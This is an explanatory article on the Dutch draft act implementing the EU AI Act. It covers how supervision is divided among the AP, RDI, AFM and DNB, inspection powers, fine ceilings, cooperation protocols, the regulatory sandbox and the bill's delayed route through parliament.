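The AFM's main objection is to how the draft divides supervision of high-risk systems. As the AFM understands it, a company's licence determines which authority supervises its systems. The AFM would supervise credit models at lenders it licenses and insurance pricing by agents who act on insurers' behalf, while DNB would supervise the models of banks and insurers. The AFM argues that the AI Act is meant to protect individuals, including consumers, and that this is the AFM's task as conduct supervisor. It wants both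 authorities to supervise the prohibitions and the high-risk requirements, each in its own role.

This argument is strong in the case of credit scoring, because a model that wrongly rejects applicants from a certain group harms them but may do little harm to the bank's finances, which are DNB's main concern. The AFM also described a practical problem, which is that it might find that a bank had broken a prohibition and trace the cause to an AI system that only DNB supervises under the high-risk rules.

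But the AFM's solution would put two supervisors on the same model, and banks might have to answer similar questions twice. The draft at least makes clear which supervisor a bank should deal with about its credit model. In either case, the AFM and DNB would need to agree on how to interpret the rules, since both would apply the same requirements to lenders. The AFM has about 6,600 licence holders of its own, and it would also supervise compliance with the transparency rules and some prohibitions at about 340 institutions with a DNB licence. The AFM nevertheless considered the draft workable under certain conditions, including a cooperation agreement with DNB.

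### Who approves the certifiers

For products, the draft leaves the notifying authorities as they are. The ministers who already approve certifiers under the product laws would also do so for AI:

- the health minister for toys, gas appliances, medical devices and consumers' protective equipment;
- the social affairs minister for lifts, pressure equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres and professionals' protective equipment;
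- the infrastructure minister for recreational craft and cableways;
- the economic affairs minister for radio equipment.

Officials from the inspectorates often do the actual work. This arrangement largely follows the final advice. In that advice, the AP and the RDI also wanted the RDI to handle applications that covered several product fields or fell outside them, but the draft contains no such general power and adds only biometrics.

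The Minister of Economic Affairs would be the notifying authority for biometric systems, and RDI staff would evaluate the organisations that apply to assess those systems. The other areas of Annex III need no notifying authority, because providers there assess their own systems. Providers of biometric systems can also choose to assess their own if they have fully applied the EU's technical standards, so the minister may receive few applications once those standards are ready.

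The draft makes an exception for biometric systems intended for the police, immigration services or asylum authorities. Under the AI Act, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body for these systems, and in the Netherlands that authority would be the AP. If a facial recognition system for the police needed an outside assessment, the AP would assess it before it came into use and supervise it afterwards. This keeps commercial certifiers away from sensitive police systems, but the AP might later have to admit that its own assessment was wrong.

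### The separation within the AP

The draft law would require the AP to keep its AI Act work separate from its data protection work. The AP had asked for such a separation, modelled on its algorithm directorate, but the draft makes it compulsory and defines it in more detail.

Under Article 6.1, one member of the AP's board, other than the chair, would be responsible for the AI Act. The board could take a decision under the AI Act only if that member voted for it. Staff working on the AI Act would also be separate from the AP's other staff, except for support services. The AP's advisory council would take on advising on trustworthy AI, including support for innovation.

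The required vote would stop the rest of the board from treating the AI Act as an extension of privacy law. The other members would still vote, so the responsible member could not decide alone. A drawback of the separation is that two parts of the AP would have to deal with a recruitment tool that broke both the GDPR and the AI Act. In written questions on the letter, CDA members of the Tweede Kamer asked how the separation would work in practice.

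Article 6.2 would give the Minister of Economic Affairs some influence over the AP's new work. The minister could make rules about the information the AP must provide, and policy rules about the sandbox, real-world tests, cooperation and coordination. Both would require consulting the Minister of Justice and Security first. In Dutch law, a policy rule is a general guideline on how an authority should use its powers, not an instruction about a particular company. The authority may depart from it in special circumstances.

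These powers do not cover the chapter on enforcement, so the minister could not use policy rules to tell the AP when to fine a company. They also exclude high-risk AI in law enforcement, migration, justice and democratic processes, where the AI Act sets the strictest conditions for independence. The finance minister could make similar policy rules for the AFM and DNB, so the government is not singling out the AP.

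The risk to the AP's independence therefore seems limited, but coordination is a weak point. The AP would coordinate supervision with the Minister of Economic Affairs, represented in practice by the RDI. They would formally be equal partners, but the Minister could make policy rules about how the AP carried out their shared task.

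## How would enforcement, cooperation and the sandbox work, and when could they start?

The market surveillance authorities would get most of their powers from the AI Act and the EU's market surveillance regulation, which, for example, lets them inspect business premises without notice. The draft implementing act, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, would make these powers usable in the Netherlands and add Dutch safeguards.

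Chapter 3 of the draft covers the prohibitions, the transparency duties and Annex III. For AI in products such as lifts and radio equipment, the government would instead add the AI Act's fines to the existing product laws.

### Inspections

Inspectors could obtain an AI system, or access to one, under a false identity. An AP inspector could, for example, sign up for a recruitment tool as an ordinary employer. This is useful because a provider that recognises an inspector's account could give it a more compliant version of the system. Dutch inspectors normally have to identify themselves when asked, but the draft lifts that duty in these cases. They would not need a judge's permission, but they would have to write a report explaining why the false identity was necessary, which false details they gave, and what they did and found.

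Dutch inspectors may normally enter any place except a home whose occupant refuses. The draft would let them enter a home without the occupant's consent if an examining magistrate authorises it beforehand, which could matter when a developer runs a business from home. The request would have to explain why entry is proportionate and why a lighter measure would not be enough.

If the magistrate refuses, Article 3.2 gives the Minister of Economic Affairs and Climate the right to appeal, even if the AP made the request. This may be a drafting error, since Article 3.4, on online content, gives that right to the authority itself. If it is intentional, the AP would depend on a minister to continue its own investigation.

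Article 3.4 applies when an AI system poses a serious risk and no other measure works. An authority could then order whoever controls a website or app to remove content, restrict access or show users a warning. If that party does not comply in time, the authority could order an online service provider, such as a hosting company, to take reasonable steps to restrict access. A magistrate would have to authorise these orders too. The orders must not lead to internet traffic being blocked or filtered, so an authority could probably do little about a foreign website whose host ignores the order.

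### Orders and fines

An authority could require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules. It could also act against a provider that has wrongly classified its system as not high-risk, and against a system that meets every requirement but still poses a risk. If the company ignores an order, the authority could take the necessary steps itself at the company's expense. Dutch administrative law allows it to impose a penalty payment instead, which the company owes if it does not comply in time.

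The draft refers to the three ceilings on fines in Article 99 of the AI Act. Each consists of a fixed amount and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover in the previous financial year. The higher of the two applies to large companies, and the lower to small and medium-sized ones.

| Breach | Ceiling | Large company, turnover €1 billion | Small firm, turnover €5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% | €70 million | €350,000 |
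| Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems and transparency | €15 million or 3% | €30 million | €150,000 |
| Giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% | €10 million | €50,000 |

Without the rule for small firms, the firm in the table could face a fine of €35 million, seven times its turnover. The amounts are maximums. When setting a fine, an authority has to consider, among other things, how serious the breach was, whether it was intentional, and whether another authority has already fined the company for the same activity. The last factor would matter when a system breaks both the AI Act and the GDPR.

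The draft applies the middle ceiling to several duties that Article 99 does not list, including reporting serious incidents and explaining to people how a high-risk system contributed to a decision about them. Another such duty is the fundamental rights impact assessment, which public bodies and some companies must carry out before they use certain high-risk systems. Monterie (2026), in *AP waarschuwt*, reported in August that the AP was already urging organisations to prepare for this assessment, although it only becomes mandatory in December 2027.

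The AI Act lets each country decide how far its authorities may fine public bodies. The draft article on fines makes no exception for them, so a municipality or the police could in principle be fined. This matters because many of the uses in Annex III, such as assessing benefit claims, are mainly government work.

Authorities could also charge companies for the cost of using their powers, at rates set by ministerial regulation. The bill does not limit this to companies that have broken the rules, so a company could have to pay for an investigation that found nothing wrong. The government may want to narrow this before the bill goes to parliament.

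### Cooperation between supervisors

In their final advice, the AP and the RDI proposed a single agreement between all the supervisors involved, with separate agreements between pairs where necessary. They also proposed a broad legal basis for sharing information, which the draft provides mainly for authorities with a formal role under the AI Act.

Article 5.1 requires the market surveillance and notifying authorities to agree on a cooperation protocol and publish it in the *Staatscourant*. The protocol must include agreements on interpreting the AI Act's terms as uniformly as possible. The authorities may give each other any information they need for their work under the Act. Under Article 5.3, the fundamental rights authorities also have to make agreements with each other and with the authorities covered by Article 5.1, as far as their work requires it.

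Under Article 5.2, the education inspectorate and other sector supervisors that are not market surveillance authorities could exchange information with a market surveillance authority only if a ministerial regulation names both bodies. The information would also have to be necessary for the recipient's statutory work on AI. Sharing would be optional, and the mandatory protocol would not include these supervisors.

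In the AP and the RDI's example of a discriminatory assessment system in schools, the AP could therefore warn the education inspectorate before taking action, if the regulation lists both. But Article 5.2 would not require this, and the inspectorate would have no right to be consulted. The two could still make a voluntary agreement. A closed list has the advantage that companies know who may receive their confidential information. However, if the regulation is not ready when the law takes effect, Article 5.2 will at first be of no use to the inspectorates.

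The AFM also asked for changes on data sharing and capacity, according to Drimble's *Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening uitvoerbaar, maar aanpassingen nodig voor effectief toezicht* (2026).

As coordinators under Article 5.4, the AP and the RDI could build up expertise and technical infrastructure and share them with the other authorities. The labour inspectorate, for example, would then not need its own specialists for every kind of model. The AP and the RDI would record how they divide the work between themselves in a separate protocol.

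In written questions in the Tweede Kamer, D66 members asked whether the AP and the RDI could draw up joint guidelines or enforcement frameworks, and JA21 members asked how the two could enforce coordination. The draft does not prevent the AP and the RDI from writing guidelines, but it gives them no power to make another authority follow them or to settle a dispute between authorities. If the AFM and DNB interpreted the same requirement for credit scoring differently, the AP and the RDI could only try to get them to agree. A company might have to wait for a court ruling to find out which interpretation was right.

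### The sandbox

The AP and the RDI advised on the regulatory sandbox in May 2024. The current plan is to have one joint sandbox for all sectors, in which the authority that would later supervise a system takes the lead. For example, a company developing a recruitment tool could ask the AP whether its method of testing for discrimination is good enough.

Sandbox participants would get legal and technical advice, but no computing infrastructure or data, and the authorities could not suspend any rules for them. The AI Act protects providers from its fines if they keep to the agreed plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith, but they remain liable for any damage they cause. At the end, the authority writes a report that the provider can use to help show that its system complies.

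Article 4.1 of the draft would make this plan law. If several authorities are competent for a system, any of them could admit it to the sandbox after informing the others. The AI Act allows participants to reuse personal data collected for another purpose in a sandbox, but only for certain systems that serve the public interest. When a participant wants to do this, the AP would also advise the lead authority on whether the conditions are met.

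Each authority could cap its sandbox capacity and would have to refuse applications above the cap. The draft sets no minimum, so an authority short of staff could offer very few places. This matters most at the AP, which would supervise a large share of Annex III. A ministerial regulation could set out who is admitted, how scarce places are divided, where to apply and what participants pay, although the AI Act makes access free for small firms in principle.

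VVD members asked how a single sandbox could serve sectors as different as aviation and online services, and why the government did not want more than one. The draft partly addresses this for aviation and similar fields by allowing a minister to include the supervisors of products in Section B of Annex I as well. JA21 members were more concerned about the risks to fundamental rights and safety, and asked how the authorities would supervise experiments in the sandbox.

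Providers of Annex III systems can also test them in real-world conditions outside the sandbox, with an authority's approval. The draft lets the authority attach conditions and fine a company that breaks them. If the authority does not decide within the 30 days set by the AI Act, the draft would grant approval automatically. The Act leaves it to national law whether a missed deadline counts as approval. Automatic approval protects companies from slow authorities, but a test of a risky system could go ahead because nobody had time to assess the application.

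The government originally wanted the sandbox ready by August 2026, and the AI omnibus has since given it another year. Article 4.1 assigns the sandbox to authorities that the same law still has to designate, so the sandbox cannot formally open before the law takes effect. The AP and the RDI can already answer companies' questions, but this does not give a company the sandbox's protection from fines. Other countries were also late. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* recorded no completed sandbox in any member state in April 2026.

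### The route through parliament

The public consultation on the draft ran from 20 April to 1 June 2026, according to SAIG's *boetes en handhaving uaiv*. At the same time, the future market surveillance authorities had to assess whether they could carry out their new tasks. The Ministry of Justice and Security, the AP, the advisory board on regulatory burden and the Council for the Judiciary also had to review the text.

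According to the letter of 20 April from the Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, the government still has to revise the bill and send it to the council of ministers, and then to the Council of State, which advises on all bills. The government then responds to that advice and submits the bill to the lower house. Once both chambers approve the bill, the government can publish it and bring it into force. The revised version also has to take account of the AI omnibus, whose final form parliament and the supervisors had not yet seen when the consultation began.

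The government will submit the bill only once it is fully funded. PRO members asked whether this meant that the supervisors would get all the extra money they need, and D66 members asked whether the new tasks would come at the expense of existing ones.

The condition prevents parliament from giving supervisors tasks they cannot afford, but it also means a budget dispute can delay the whole law. As of early December 2026, the bill does not appear to have reached the lower house, and the April draft is still the latest public version.

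The motion tabled in the Tweede Kamer on 17 November 2026 asks the government to find out what supervision requires. It would not itself provide any money, and motions do not legally bind the government, even if a majority supports them.

If the government waits for the spring budget memorandum of 2027, which normally appears by 1 June, both chambers would have about six months to pass the law before the rules for Annex III start to apply on 2 December 2027. That is possible, but leaves little time for amendments or a summer recess. The sandbox deadline of 2 August 2027 would be even harder to meet. The government could avoid this time pressure by finding the money earlier or by proposing a separate, shorter law for the most urgent parts.

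### What authorities can do until then

*Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen* (Monterie, 2026) describes the transparency rules as legally enforceable from August 2026. In the Netherlands this is true at most for systems that the EU's AI Office supervises, because the Dutch authorities do not yet have their powers under the Act.

Dutch authorities can still use other laws. In 2024 the AP fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million under the GDPR for building a database of faces scraped from the internet. The AI Act now also prohibits such scraping. The ACM can use consumer law, and product inspectorates can act against unsafe products, whether or not AI is the cause.

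On 29 October 2026 the AP pointed to possible risks in debt collectors' growing use of AI, according to Nieuws.nl's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* (2026). Debt collectors process personal data, so the AP could investigate them under the GDPR.

These laws do not cover everything the AI Act does. In its letter, the government acknowledges that manipulation often but not always involves personal data. When it does not, the AP cannot use the GDPR, and the ACM can act only where consumer law applies. A private individual who publishes a deepfake of a fictional event without saying that it is artificial might also fall outside both laws.

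The AP will probably never be able to fine companies under the AI Act for what they did before the implementing act took effect. Dutch administrative law allows a fine only if the law had already defined both the offence and the penalty when the offence took place. The AP could still act against a practice that continues after the implementing act takes effect.

### Careful design or speed

The government defends the delay by pointing out that many existing authorities will have to work together in a new system, which it wanted to design carefully. PRO members called the delay part of a pattern in which the Netherlands introduces digital legislation too late. The AP and the RDI had been asking for quick action since 2024, especially on the prohibitions.

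The government's argument is reasonable for high-risk AI, because those rules do not apply yet and the AFM's objections show that a rushed division of work could cause problems for years. The argument is weaker for the prohibitions, which have applied since February 2025. Both the advice and the draft would assign supervision of most of them to the AP, so the government could have designated the AP for these first and settled the rest later. The draft is also still incomplete despite the extra time. Article 7.2, on registering high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, contains only the placeholder "PM", and the draft leaves several difficult divisions of work to ministerial regulations.

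VVD and PRO members also asked whether the delay could lead the European Commission to take action. In early December 2026, there was no publicly known infringement procedure against the Netherlands over the missing authorities. With so many member states late, the Commission may have little reason to single out the Netherlands, but that could change as others finish their laws and the date when the high-risk rules apply gets closer.
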